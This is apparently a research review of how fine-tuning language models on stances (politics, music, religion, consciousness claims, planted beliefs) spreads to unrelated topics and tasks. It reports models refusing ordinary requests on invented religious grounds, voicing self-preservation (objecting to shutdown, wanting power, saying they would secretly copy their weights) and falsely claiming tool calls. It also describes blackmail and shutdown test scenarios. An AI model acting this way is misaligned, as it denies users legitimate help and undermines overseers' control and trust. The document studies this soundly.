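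Chen and colleagues also used a different set of questions, the Political Compass Test, and a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training topic, and Llama-2-7B by only 0.03 to 0.34. Left-leaning training moved Llama-2-7B by 0.52 to 0.71. So the shifts aren't an artifact of GPT-4's labels, and Llama-2-7B again moved further left than right.

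They conclude that larger models are more susceptible, assuming that GPT-3.5 is larger than the Llama models. This inference is weak because GPT-3.5 differs from Llama-2-7B in much besides size, and when they added Llama-2-13B, its scores shifted less than those of the 7B version. They attribute the smaller shift to the 13B model's stronger initial left lean.

In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 labelled only 35 per cent of the right-leaning answers about science as right-leaning and 64 per cent as neutral. Yet training GPT-3.5 on them raised its score on guns from −0.11 to 0.88, almost as high as training on right-leaning answers about guns did (0.92). The researchers do not dwell on this result, but it suggests that answers that mostly seem neutral individually can carry a strong political signal together.

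### From economics to criminal justice

Graham and colleagues centred their study on such data. Their economics answers contain nothing that a content filter would flag. On the question of the best tax base, the right-leaning version recommends taxing consumption at low rates because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning version recommends taxing capital income and wealth because they are concentrated among the rich, and economists defend both positions.

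They trained GPT-4.1 on three variants of this material, with four passes through each dataset. The academic and assistant variants are the dry and chatbot-style versions compared earlier, with 200 questions each. The applied variant has 62 practical questions on topics like portfolios, revenue forecasts and pricing, similar to what a financial firm might use for fine-tuning.

Their first measure is breadth. For a prompt $p$ and a category of questions $k$, a judge model gives each answer a score $s_k$ from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift is the difference between the average scores of the fine-tuned and the starting model:

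$$\Delta_k(p) = \bar{s}_k(p, m_{ft}) - \bar{s}_k(p, m_{base})$$

They average this over the prompts in the category. If the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, they count the training as having affected that category, and breadth is the range of categories affected. The judge is GPT-4.1, which is also the model they fine-tune.

| Category | Academic: right | Academic: left | Assistant: right | Assistant: left | Applied: right | Applied: left |
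|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | +0.17 | −0.12 | +0.17 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.11 | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.24 | +0.16 | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.14 | +0.18 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.16 | +0.16 |
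| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.08 | +0.17 | −0.09 | +0.17 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.22 | +0.18 | −0.16 | +0.17 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.14 | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.06 | +0.14 | −0.09 | +0.12 |

All sixty shifts go in the direction of the training data, and their intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. However, chance differences between runs would be very unlikely to produce sixty shifts in that direction.

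The shifts in other categories are also large relative to the shift on economics itself. On 25 economics questions held out from the academic data, right-leaning training moved the score by −0.23 and left-leaning training by +0.26. The average shift over the ten other categories was about 0.2 in each case. Answers about eight kinds of everyday preference also shifted, but less, while answers to a control set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills did not.

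Graham and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1's own political leanings could have biased its judgements, so they ran two tests that need no judge. Given 159 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the academic model trained on right-leaning data chose the left-leaning option 23 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the left-trained model and 60 per cent for the balanced one.

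The other test used OpinionsQA, 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the probabilities the model gave to the options matched the answers of Democrats and of Republicans, then subtracted the Republican similarity from the Democratic one. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was slightly closer to Democrats, at +0.047. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics lowered this to +0.008, and fine-tuning on left-leaning economics raised it to +0.072.

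The results behind these averages varied widely by topic. On the 2020 survey about guns, the left-trained model scored +0.21 and the right-trained one −0.03. On the surveys about race, automation and trust in science, the two models' scores differed by at most 0.01. The result for race is surprising because the right-trained model's written answers changed most alarmingly on that topic.

Graham and colleagues asked each model 20 times what it thought about each of eight groups or issues, such as immigrants, women in leadership and gay marriage. The judge rated none of GPT-4.1's answers as extreme. It rated 28 per cent of answers as extreme for the model trained on right-leaning academic economics, including claims that differences between racial groups are largely inherited. The interval is wide, from 7 to 48 per cent, because there were only eight questions. The share was 2 per cent for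 the assistant variant and 8 per cent for the applied variant. None of the three balanced models gave any extreme answers, which is good evidence that the side taken in the training data caused the extreme answers in the other models.

The left-trained academic model scored only 1 per cent on the eight questions, but most of them name groups that right-wing extremists attack. On 85 prompts about hard-left views, its average extremity rose from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some answers were sympathetic to political violence.

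A matching set of 85 prompts about hard-right views gave a less clear result. The right-trained and balanced models both scored 0.28, against 0.09 for GPT-4.1. In a rerun with more samples, the right-trained model scored 0.40 and the balanced model 0.29. Many of these prompts push towards an extreme answer, for example by stating a bigoted claim as if everybody accepted it. The scores are therefore probably partly due to models being less resistant to such pressure after any economics training.

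Another test, unrelated to opinions, consisted of 160 choices between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. GPT-4.1 chose right over left 45 per cent of the time, the academic right-trained model 49 per cent and the left-trained model 36 per cent. A similar gap appeared between starboard and port, but none between east and west. Economic views give no reason to prefer turning left, so some of what the training changes must be loose association between words. The researchers suspect that this effect is shallow.

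### Country music, workplace advice and food safety

A reader might expect views on economics to come with views on crime, since both subjects are political, but musical taste is further from politics. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short exchanges about songs, genres and concerts, with one set of answers in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country music and another in the voice of a progressive who likes pop and hip-hop.

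The country-music data moved GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice by −0.30, on the environment by −0.31 and on education by −0.32. The hip-hop data moved them by +0.20, +0.13 and +0.18. These shifts are about as large as those from the economics data, although the music models were trained on about a tenth as much text. On OpinionsQA, the country-music model was the only one clearly closer to Republicans than to Democrats, at −0.058.

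However, the data expressed social attitudes as well as musical tastes. When asked what to play for children, for example, the country fan recommends Johnny Cash and lyrics that "aren't filthy". A handful of such remarks may cause much of the spillover. We can't tell how much taste alone contributes without a version of the data that keeps the songs and drops the attitudes.

Fine-tuning on a set of 50 workplace questions had a similar effect. The answers read like a human-resources consultant's advice and tend to attribute individual problems to structural causes, such as a rule that everybody must return to the office, which falls hardest on carers and disabled employees. GPT-4.1 moved left by an average of 0.15 over the ten categories, nearly as much as after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics (0.17 in the same comparison). The researchers describe the slant as incidental to the task,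 but some answers take a firm side on disputed matters such as pronouns, so this set is closer to ordinary stance training than the practical finance questions are.

The food-safety experiment replaced the left-right scale with one from rigorously scientific (0) to credulous (1). It fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about subjects such as refrigeration and bacteria. One copy was trained on accurate answers in a plain style, a second on accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, and a third on false answers, such as the claim that you can trust your senses over a thermometer.

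The copy trained on accurate answers about refrigerators in the wellness voice moved by +0.49 on religion, +0.55 on architecture and +0.37 on pet care. Answers to the control questions about hobbies, which had barely moved on the political scale, moved by +0.27 on this one, more than answers about general science (+0.21). Games and crafts offer little to be credulous about, so a more likely explanation is that the model used the magazine voice in every answer and the judge scored the voice. Tone may therefore also explain part of the shift on religion or pet care.

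A test more relevant to belief used 40 prompts in which a user describes a delusion or a dangerous health plan. On a scale where 1 means the model fully pushes back, GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the wellness-voice model 0.58 and the false-answers model 0.10. These drops alone don't establish a change of substance. Pushback can evidently fall for reasons unrelated to pseudoscience, since the right-leaning practical finance model, which had learned nothing about health, scored 0.51.

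The copy trained on false answers also scored 16 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every other model in the study stayed within one point of GPT-4.1's score, so general confusion is a poor explanation of the political shifts.

### What a few examples in the prompt can do

The second measure of Graham and colleagues is amplification. It asks how much of the shift comes from the training itself, and how much GPT-4.1 would show if it merely saw some of the same examples. They put five question-and-answer pairs from the training data into the prompt, told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and measured the shift $\Delta_{fs}$ in the same way as before. Amplification in a category is then

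$$\Delta_{ft} - \Delta_{fs}$$

Prompting and fine-tuning had similar effects on economics itself. The prompt moved the held-out answers by −0.22 with right-leaning examples and by +0.22 with left-leaning ones. The two methods differed more on the other topics. The averages below cover the ten categories in the table above and come from a separate run of the evaluation, with five random draws of examples for the prompt.

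| Economics data | Fine-tuning | Five examples in the prompt | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| Right-leaning | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.20 |

The left-leaning examples produced about three quarters of the shift without any change to the weights. The right-leaning examples produced almost none of it. On criminal justice, they moved the answers slightly to the left (+0.07), while fine-tuning moved them well to the right (−0.28).

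Graham and colleagues recommend the prompt as an easy way to preview the direction that fine-tuning will take. This worked for left-leaning data. With the right-leaning data, however, the prompt moved the model slightly to the left on crime policy, while fine-tuning moved it far to the right. The researchers note that prompting and fine-tuning differ most where fine-tuning produces answers that safety training would normally suppress. GPT-4.1's initial lean to the left may also contribute, since left-leaning examples require less change.

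Amplification, however, compares a prompt containing five examples with fine-tuning on 200, each used four times. A prompt with all 200 might close some of the gap. Until someone tests this, the measure can't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of more evidence about the speaker.

The researchers list several limits. They chose the categories by hand, so they would miss a shift in a direction they hadn't thought of. They tested only two ideological scales and one kind of training, supervised fine-tuning, on models that do not reason at length before answering. The first limit affects breadth most directly, because the number of categories a shift reaches depends on which categories the researchers included.

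### A model that claims to be conscious

In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take a stance on a non-partisan subject, its own consciousness. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short exchanges in which the model says that it is conscious, mixed with 600 ordinary exchanges from Alpaca. A judge model then recorded how often the fine-tuned model's answers expressed each of 20 preferences or opinions. Graham and colleagues compared these rates with two sets of their own, one from GPT-4.1 with ten of the training examples in its prompt and the other from GPT-4.1 instructed to pretend to be conscious. The table shows the percentages for 12 of the 20 preferences or opinions.

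| Expressed preference or opinion | Fine-tuned | Ten examples | Told to pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about humans | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| AI that improves itself is a good thing overall | 94 | 50 | 73 |
| Deserves moral consideration | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| Against training on false documents | 55 | 20 | 100 |
| Negative about a change of persona | 54 | 28 | 97 |
| Wants more power | 51 | 87 | 100 |
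| Negative about deletion of its weights | 33 | 14 | 100 |
| Negative about being shut down | 25 | 12 | 97 |
| Wants more autonomy | 9 | 9 | 80 |
| Against being subservient | 6 | 7 | 100 |
| Wants a physical body | 5 | 12 | 46 |
| Negative about monitoring of its written reasoning | 2 | 8 | 70 |

The comparison leaves out GPT-4.1's rates before the training, so the training may not have caused a high rate. An ordinary assistant would probably also say that it cares about humans. The low rates are more informative. If the fine-tuned model objects to monitoring of its reasoning in 2 per cent of its answers, the training cannot have raised that rate by more than two percentage points. By the same reasoning, learning to claim consciousness gave the model almost no desire for a body, autonomy or an end to serving people.

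One objection to calling any of this spillover is that the preferences follow from the claim to be conscious. A conscious being has interests, so it deserves moral consideration and loses something if it is deleted. On this view, the questions about deletion and shutdown are closer to directly related queries than to tangential ones, and the model is being consistent, much like a model that applies a planted fact about oven temperatures to an oven's software.

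The objection has some force for moral consideration and for deletion. But if the model were inferring these opinions from its claim to be conscious, it should favour moral consideration in nearly 100 per cent of its answers, as happens under the instruction to pretend. The fine-tuned model does so in only 63 per cent. It expresses concern about deletion in a third of its answers and about a change of persona in more than half, even though deletion would end whatever consciousness it claims to have. A wish for more power also doesn't follow from being conscious. The results fit neither strict inference nor a complete change of character.

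The instruction to pretend gave very different results, with 13 of the 20 rates at 77 per cent or more. Objections to subservience reached 100 per cent, compared with 6 for the fine-tuned model. The word "pretend" invites a performance, and conscious machines in fiction tend to resent their makers. The ten examples came much closer to fine-tuning on average, which Graham and colleagues take as support for their preview method. But the averages make the method look more accurate than it is, since the two rates differ by 14 points on a typical item. The examples overstate the desire for power by 36 points and understate approval of self-improving AI by 44.

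All these rates measure what the model says about itself. A model that objects to shutdown in an answer wouldn't necessarily do anything to avoid it, so a changed preference here is still a changed opinion. Hunter and colleagues found that training open models on claims of sentience raised self-preservation, but that finding has the same limit because a judge scored written answers there too.

### Training on data that take no side

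In all the experiments so far, the data argue for something. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population instead. If 54 per cent of Americans call spending on education a top priority and 34 per cent call it important but not a top priority, the model should give those options probabilities of 0.54 and 0.34. The training loss compares the two distributions:

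$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x)$$

where $P(v \mid x)$ is the share of people who chose option $v$ on question $x$, and $Q(v \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the letter of that option. The loss is lowest when the two match.

Jo used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and Pew surveys on eight topics, including religion, gender, politics, technology and the COVID-19 pandemic. Training on one topic brought the model closer to human answers on another in all but one combination of topics. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19, and on the culture around technology after training on technology companies and AI. Jo infers that the transfer depends on how closely the topics are related.

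Much of the improvement on unseen questions may come from the model spreading its probability more evenly across the options. Small chat models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, while people disagree, so a more even spread brings a model closer to almost any survey. In Jo's figures, the average distance from human answers on unseen questions fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. Flattening the starting model's probabilities by one fixed amount, without training, reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of that improvement. The trained model also became less certain and less accurate on MMLU, an exam with one correct answer per question, as one would expect if it had learned to spread its probability across the answer letters. Differences between pairs of topics suggest that content also matters, but measuring how much would require a control trained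 on shuffled survey results.

Jo found no discernible difference between the free-form answers of the starting model and those of the model trained on a mixture of survey topics. Jo collected 100 of the trained model's replies to each of eight open prompts, including what it thought of the death penalty and of universal healthcare. Jo compared the replies by reading them, so a small change in the balance of opinion could have gone unnoticed. Even so, Jo's model, which was trained on answer letters, changed only in which letters it chose, whereas Graham and colleagues trained their models on written answers and saw changes on multiple-choice questions too.

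An informal experiment went further and removed the opinions from the training data. Two researchers tested whether a model takes on the political views of the people who rate its answers, even when the conversations are about neutral subjects. They call this effect subliminal preference transfer. They used DPO to train four copies of a Qwen model with half a billion weights, each on about 600 pairs of replies ranked by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with public opinion in the four countries.

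No copy was reliably closer to its own country. The American and British copies had an advantage of about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the Chilean and Mexican copies had disadvantages of 0.03 and 0.02, and all four intervals included zero. This is only weak evidence against such transfer, because the training left so little trace of any kind. A classifier using 22 features of style could tell the American copy's writing from the British copy's only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

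### Why some effects spread further than others

The broad results come from data that suggest a recognisable type of person. Graham and colleagues' data allow a fairly clean comparison, because besides the country and hip-hop fans they include the classical-music snob, who has strong opinions and a distinctive voice but no obvious party. The snob data have 150 questions and much longer answers. GPT-4.1 trained on them moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) and to the left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10), while the intervals for criminal justice, science, health and education included zero. The political shift was therefore smaller and less consistent than with the fans, despite more text and firmer opinions. The one-line sports preferences in Terry's study identify a type of person even less clearly, and the political answers after that training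 were scattered.

This favours the explanation that the model learns a persona over the explanation that each trained opinion shifts opinions on the most closely related topics, since country music is no more related to crime policy than Brahms is. It also fits the result for science in IdeoINST, where a thousand mild answers all implied the same kind of speaker.

The effect also depends on the starting model. The same economics data shifted Gemma-3's written answers much less than GPT-4.1's, which may be partly due to the amount of training. The Gemma-3 results given earlier come from low-rank adaptation at rank 64, with eight passes through the data. At rank 32, the effect of the right-leaning data was about half as large, and that of the left-leaning data about two thirds as large. Halving the number of passes at rank 64 reduced both effects slightly. A weak effect in a lightly trained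 model therefore does not rule out that more training would affect other topics.

Adding ordinary examples to the fine-tuning data reduces the spillover, but by how much depends on the stance. Graham and colleagues mixed their 200 economics examples with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks. The left-trained model kept half of its average shift and still differed from GPT-4.1 in all ten categories. The right-trained model kept about a tenth of its shift and differed only on the environment and science. Graham and colleagues suggest that training against the model's initial lean loses more of its effect when the data includes other material.

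Chen and colleagues found spillover even with much heavier dilution. They mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender into the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, roughly one in fifty, and Llama-2-7B's scores on the economy, immigration and race moved substantially towards the side of those answers. Compared with the GPT-4.1 study, they used five times as many political examples, those examples stated opinions outright, and their test prompt asked for a political position. Any of these differences could explain why they found spillover at one part in fifty, while diluting the political data to one part in two nearly erased the right-leaning effect in GPT-4.1. Neither study varied these factors separately.

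## Experiments on recommendations, advice and classification

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes an experiment on models fine-tuned on multi-turn conversations expressing liberal or conservative beliefs. Unusually for a single study, it tests the models on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and an applied task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift became smaller as the questions moved further in meaning from the training data, but the training still influenced behaviour on the gender-bias task.

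They also fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. To produce such documents, a model writes thousands of varied texts that all presuppose the same claims. The documents changed the models' sentiment on directly related queries, but not their answers to tangential queries or their behaviour on applied tasks. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on beliefs implanted as facts.

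The study's abstract reports this pattern without effect sizes, so the influence on gender bias could be large or barely detectable. Its direction is also unclear. "Influence" could mean that conservative conversations made a model's choices more stereotyped and liberal ones made them less so, as one might expect, or that both models shifted in the same direction.

The gender-bias task may also be closer to the training data than it looks. Liberals and conservatives disagree about gender roles, and training conversations that cover either outlook broadly are likely to discuss them. Training only on conversations about taxation would be a harder test of whether a stance spills over into this task.

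The two kinds of training differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why the conversations had more effect than the documents. Conversations, unlike the documents, have the same form as most of the tests. A conversation also shows somebody holding a view, while an article about factory farming can present facts and leave readers to decide what to do about them. And a whole political outlook is relevant to many more tasks than medical overdiagnosis is. Other experiments suggest which of these differences matter.

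### Refusing what a creed forbids

In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, 1a3orn (2025) asked whether a model that has learned to call something wrong will also decline to help with it. The subject stays the same but the task changes, as when a model trained to oppose abortion gives pregnancy advice. The stance is clearly relevant to the new task, since people often refuse to help with things they think are wrong.

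Ordinary assistants already refuse to help with murder or bombs, and the web now contains many of their conversations, so a model can pick up such refusals in pretraining. To avoid this, 1a3orn trained a 12-billion-parameter base model from Mistral on Catholicism, which forbids many things that assistants normally help with.

The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation and 6,000 prompts with answers. Of these, 45 per cent were ordinary factual questions and 45 per cent were questions answered in the voice of a Catholic, on subjects such as baptism, abortion and why God created the world. The remaining 10 per cent were refusals, for example because the prompt was gibberish or the answer required live information. None of the examples refused a request on moral grounds.

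The fine-tuned model refused 80 per cent of about 40 requests that conflict with Catholic teaching. When one user asked for help with an essay on how contraception has made the world better, the model replied that contraception had not done so. It also refused 8 per cent of 40 requests chosen to be unrelated to Catholicism. One of those refusals was arguably correct, because the user wanted reasons to reject common arguments against Communism, which the Church specifically teaches against. In a stranger case, the model refused to help someone persuade a friend to stop playing online games, saying this would mean deceiving or manipulating the friend, and suggested encouraging prayer and charity instead.

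The non-moral refusals were essential. When 1a3orn left them out and used equal numbers of Catholic and ordinary answers, the refusal rate on the offending requests fell to 17 per cent, with another 17 per cent deflected or half answered. The model was trained on slightly more Catholic answers than before (3,000 instead of 2,700), so less training on Catholic answers can't explain the fall. With about 40 requests in each test, the 95 per cent interval around the 63-point gap is about ±17 points.

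1a3orn suggests that someone who tries to answer every question, however garbled, is abnormally compliant, and that a model imitating such a person would also lack moral scruples. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on thousands of answers and no refusals gives a refusal very little probability, and disapproval of the request may not raise that probability enough to matter. On either explanation, whether a stance shows up in a task depends on both how well the model has learned the stance and which responses are available to it.

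The refusal rate also misses part of the effect. When a user asked for three reasons why abortion is good, the model trained without refusals first denied that abortion is good, then listed arguments that pro-choice advocates might make, and ended by recommending adoption and support for mothers. The judge model classified this as compliance, since the user got the arguments. Someone who wanted them for a debate would probably find the answer slanted.

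There is no reported result for a model trained on the non-moral refusals without the Catholic answers. Such a model might refuse some of the 40 requests because it was trained to refuse. This probably explains few of the refusals, because the refusal rate on unrelated requests was low and the published refusals mostly cite Catholic teaching. A more serious limitation is that many of the requests are similar to the training questions. For example, a request for arguments in favour of abortion is close to the training prompt about whether the Church should change its position on abortion.

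### A religion that nobody follows

Many people have written about what Catholics refuse to do, so the model could have learned in pretraining to link the creed with the refusals. 1a3orn therefore invented a religion, Gramenism, whose god is an eternal blade of grass and whose followers avoid monoculture in their fields, lawns and diet. After training on about 12,000 examples, mixed in the same proportions as before, the model refused about 60 per cent of the requests that conflict with Gramenist principles.

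Of the three Gramenist refusals that 1a3orn quotes, two respond to users who wanted the model to explain why Gramenism is dumb. A follower of almost any religion might refuse that, and plenty of texts in pretraining show believers taking offence. Only the third, a refusal to help plant a monoculture lawn, depends on what Gramenism teaches. It is a better test of whether a model can get from a belief to an action by itself, because no text in pretraining shows a Gramenist declining to help with a lawn.

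Gramenism forbids single-grain bread, but when asked for a recipe, the model supplied one and explained that the bread honours "the divine unity of one grain". It had learned to use the religion's language without learning this rule. 1a3orn expects larger models to make fewer such mistakes, because in the Catholic experiment the model with 12 billion weights refused more often than the one with 4 billion.

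The model also applied Gramenism to subjects well outside its doctrine. When a user asked for three reasons why liberal economics is false, the model replied that liberal economics practises monoculture, breaks the sacred law of diversity and treats people as isolated units. The model didn't choose which side to argue, since the user had asked for criticism, but it drew its arguments from the religion.

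1a3orn calls all of this preliminary and does not consider model judges particularly reliable. The training was also much broader than a few hundred answers about one contested topic, since it taught a coherent worldview with metaphysics, history and rules for daily life. 1a3orn doubts that models learn to act on their stated values when the developer isn't trying to instil such a worldview. A narrow stance might affect requests on its own topic in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

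### Facts that a task requires

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a null result for documents, whereas the models trained by Slocum and colleagues did use planted facts in applied tasks. A difference between the tasks may explain this apparent conflict. The code for Slocum and colleagues' smart oven needed the planted temperature, but a model can write a good dinner recipe without bringing up factory farming. The facts about factory farming would change the recipe only if the model treated them as a reason to leave out the meat.

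*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* tests a claim that lies between a fact and a stance. The planted story is that in 2027 a research consortium finds that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons, whose interests create obligations for the people who deploy them. The author generated 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each and trained Qwen3-32B on them three times over. (Slocum and colleagues used 40,000, mixed with as many ordinary documents.)

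The model treated the story as true on most of the tests that Slocum and colleagues had devised. These included open questions, estimates that depend on whether the story is true, applied tasks indirectly related to it, and a debate in which another model tried to persuade it to drop the claim. The comparison was an alternative story in which the same consortium decides that AI systems are not moral persons.

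The author then described an AI system that was caught taking money from its user's bitcoin wallet and defended itself by pointing to the degrading unpaid work it had done. On 50 questions about the case, the starting model almost never sided with the AI system, while the fine-tuned model did so in 38 per cent of its answers. A summary of the story in the starting model's prompt had a considerably larger effect than fine-tuning. The 50 questions are five versions each of ten questions, so they provide less information than 50 independent questions would.

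Longer tests used Petri, a tool in which one model talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns and another scores the conversation. In an interview about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. The documents had described 11 particular systems from 2027 as moral persons, and Qwen3-32B was not one of them.

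Five workplace scenarios produced little difference between the fine-tuned and starting models. In these, the model under test

- received notice of its own shutdown, with access to the script that would carry it out;
- found evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the executive who planned to shut it down;
- had to delete another AI system that had expressed a preference for continuing to exist;
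- could make unauthorised payments to an AI system that complained about unpaid work;
- had to choose whether a human or an AI system with an equivalent need would receive resources.

A sixth scenario, which involved leaking documents about the mistreatment of AI systems, was inconclusive. The fine-tuned model kept claiming to have made tool calls that it hadn't, and its worrying scores came mostly from these false claims.

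The model's behavior in the shutdown scenario may be consistent with what it said in the interview. There, it described copying its weights as legitimate and disabling a shutdown as illegitimate, and a model that acted on this view would also leave the shutdown script alone. The choice between a human and an AI system is better evidence of a gap between words and actions, because a model that had accepted the moral standing of AI systems would have a reason to choose differently and no rule against it.

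Five runs per scenario are too few to rule out an occasional change. A new behaviour that occurred in one run out of ten would be absent from all five runs 59 per cent of the time. The belief may also have needed a cue. In ordinary conversation, the model rarely mentioned the story unless something recalled it, such as the year 2027 or the term "long-horizon", which the documents used for the systems in question. Many of the belief tests contained that term, which could explain how a model can pass them, including some on applied tasks, yet behave as before when a task lacks the cue.

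The form of the training data is probably part of the explanation too. Zhao and colleagues found in *From Style to Facts* that models generalise knowledge much better from questions and answers than from articles, and that they struggle to use fine-tuned knowledge in reasoning with several steps, even after training on similar examples. Getting from documents about farming to a changed dinner recipe takes several steps, whereas refusing to defend abortion follows fairly directly from the answer that abortion is wrong.

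Wider spread isn't always a sign of better understanding. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model consistently changed its beliefs related to the planted facts, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the control beliefs more stable but did not always change the related ones much. A small model's answers on an applied task could change just as indiscriminately, so experiments on facts also need tasks to which the planted claim is irrelevant.

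### Classifiers trained on partisan text

Classification leaves a model much less freedom than advice does, because the model has to choose one of a few labels, and often someone has already decided which is correct. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) measured how political training affects how well a model detects hate speech and misinformation. The main model was RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks and doesn't hold conversations, so the work is a poor guide to the size of effects in current assistants, but its design is more careful than most.

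They continued RoBERTa's training on left-leaning or right-leaning text, either news articles or Reddit posts, after filtering out potentially hateful posts. This produced a left-right pair of models for each type of text. They checked each model's politics by having it complete "I ___ with this statement" for the items of the Political Compass Test. On a scale from −10 to 10, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved the social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a large change in the liberal direction. Most of the other shifts were fairly small.

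Each model then received the same classifier training, on at least 76,000 labelled examples for hate speech and about 20,700 for misinformation. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct for each label. The two hate-speech columns are for different splits of the same collection.

| Political training | Hate speech, identity split | Hate speech, demographic split | Misinformation |
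|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |

The models within each pair differ by less than a point on hate speech, but the left-leaning models score about two points higher on misinformation. The misinformation data consist of political claims and include far fewer training examples, and either fact could explain the larger gap.

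If stance were the cause, a larger political shift should produce a larger gap in accuracy. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score more than news text did (1.60 against 0.64 on average), but news text changed the economic score more (0.90 against 0.61). The accuracy gap on misinformation was 2.1 points for the news pair and 1.8 for the Reddit pair, which matches the order of the economic shifts but not the social ones. With only two pairs, either result could be due to chance.

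Feng and colleagues focused more on which groups the models fail to protect when they miss hate speech. They report accuracy for each of ten target groups and conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting attacks on minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting attacks on dominant groups such as men and white people. For each pair of models, the table shows the left-leaning model's accuracy minus the right-leaning model's, calculated from their figures.

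| Target of the hate speech | News pair | Reddit pair |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +1.12 | +1.81 |
| Muslims | +1.30 | +0.64 |
| LGBTQ+ people | +1.28 | +1.53 |
| Jews | +0.11 | +0.50 |
| Asian people | +0.93 | +0.94 |
| Latinx people | +1.31 | +1.84 |
| Women | +0.37 | +1.39 |
| Christians | −1.80 | 0.00 |
| Men | −1.30 | +2.51 |
| White people | −0.13 | −1.73 |

The finding about minorities is well supported, since the difference is positive in both pairs for all six minority groups and for women. The finding about dominant groups is much weaker. For Christians, the right-leaning advantage comes entirely from the news pair, and for white people almost entirely from the Reddit pair. For men, the two pairs give opposite results, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst of the four at recognising hatred of men. Overall accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points between repeated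 runs, and figures for a single group are probably noisier, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In misinformation detection, left-leaning models were better at catching false claims from right-leaning outlets and worse with left-leaning ones such as CNN, and the reverse was true of right-leaning models. Some outlets may have had very few test items. One model's accuracy was 96.30 per cent on *National Review*, which matches 26 correct answers out of 27, and 82.35 per cent on the *Washington Times*, which matches 14 out of 17.

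Two examples show how a stance could affect such a task. Donald Trump claimed that crime was reaching record levels, and Bernie Sanders claimed that people in Flint were paying three times more for poisoned water than he paid for clean water in Vermont. Both claims are labeled "fake" in the dataset. Both right-leaning models classified Trump's claim as true and both left-leaning models classified Sanders's as true, while the RoBERTa model without political training classified both as fake. A classifier that cannot look anything up has to rely on a claim's wording, and political training could easily affect which wording it classifies as true.

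However, left-leaning and right-leaning text differ in more than stance. Left-leaning forums may discuss slurs against minorities more often, which would teach a model to recognise them without giving it any opinion. Feng and colleagues also trained models on centrist news and on non-political Reddit posts. These models would have made good neutral controls, but the comparison on hate speech and misinformation includes only the partisan models and the original RoBERTa.

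Combining the partisan models' predictions raised accuracy to 90.21 and 91.84 on the two hate-speech splits and to 90.88 on misinformation, above any single model. Feng and colleagues see the gain as a benefit of combining several political perspectives. It shows that the models make different mistakes, but combining models usually helps even when they differ only in random details of training. A comparison with a combination of four non-partisan copies would have shown how much the politics contributed.

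*Covert Bias* (2024) took a related approach with newer models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which classified stances and hate speech. For stance detection, the researchers fine-tuned both models on the examples labelled "against". For misogyny, the training data included 11,931 comments from AskMen, a Reddit forum, because men are the opposing group. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the same models before this training.

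This design can't isolate the effect of an opinion. A model trained only on "against" examples may choose that label more often simply because the label is familiar. Training on thousands of informal comments will also change a model in many ways besides what it says about women. For stance detection, a second copy trained on examples labelled "in favour" would show whether the label or the opinion matters. For misogyny, a copy trained on comments from a Reddit forum about cooking, for example, would control for the style of Reddit.

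### Distance and room for judgement

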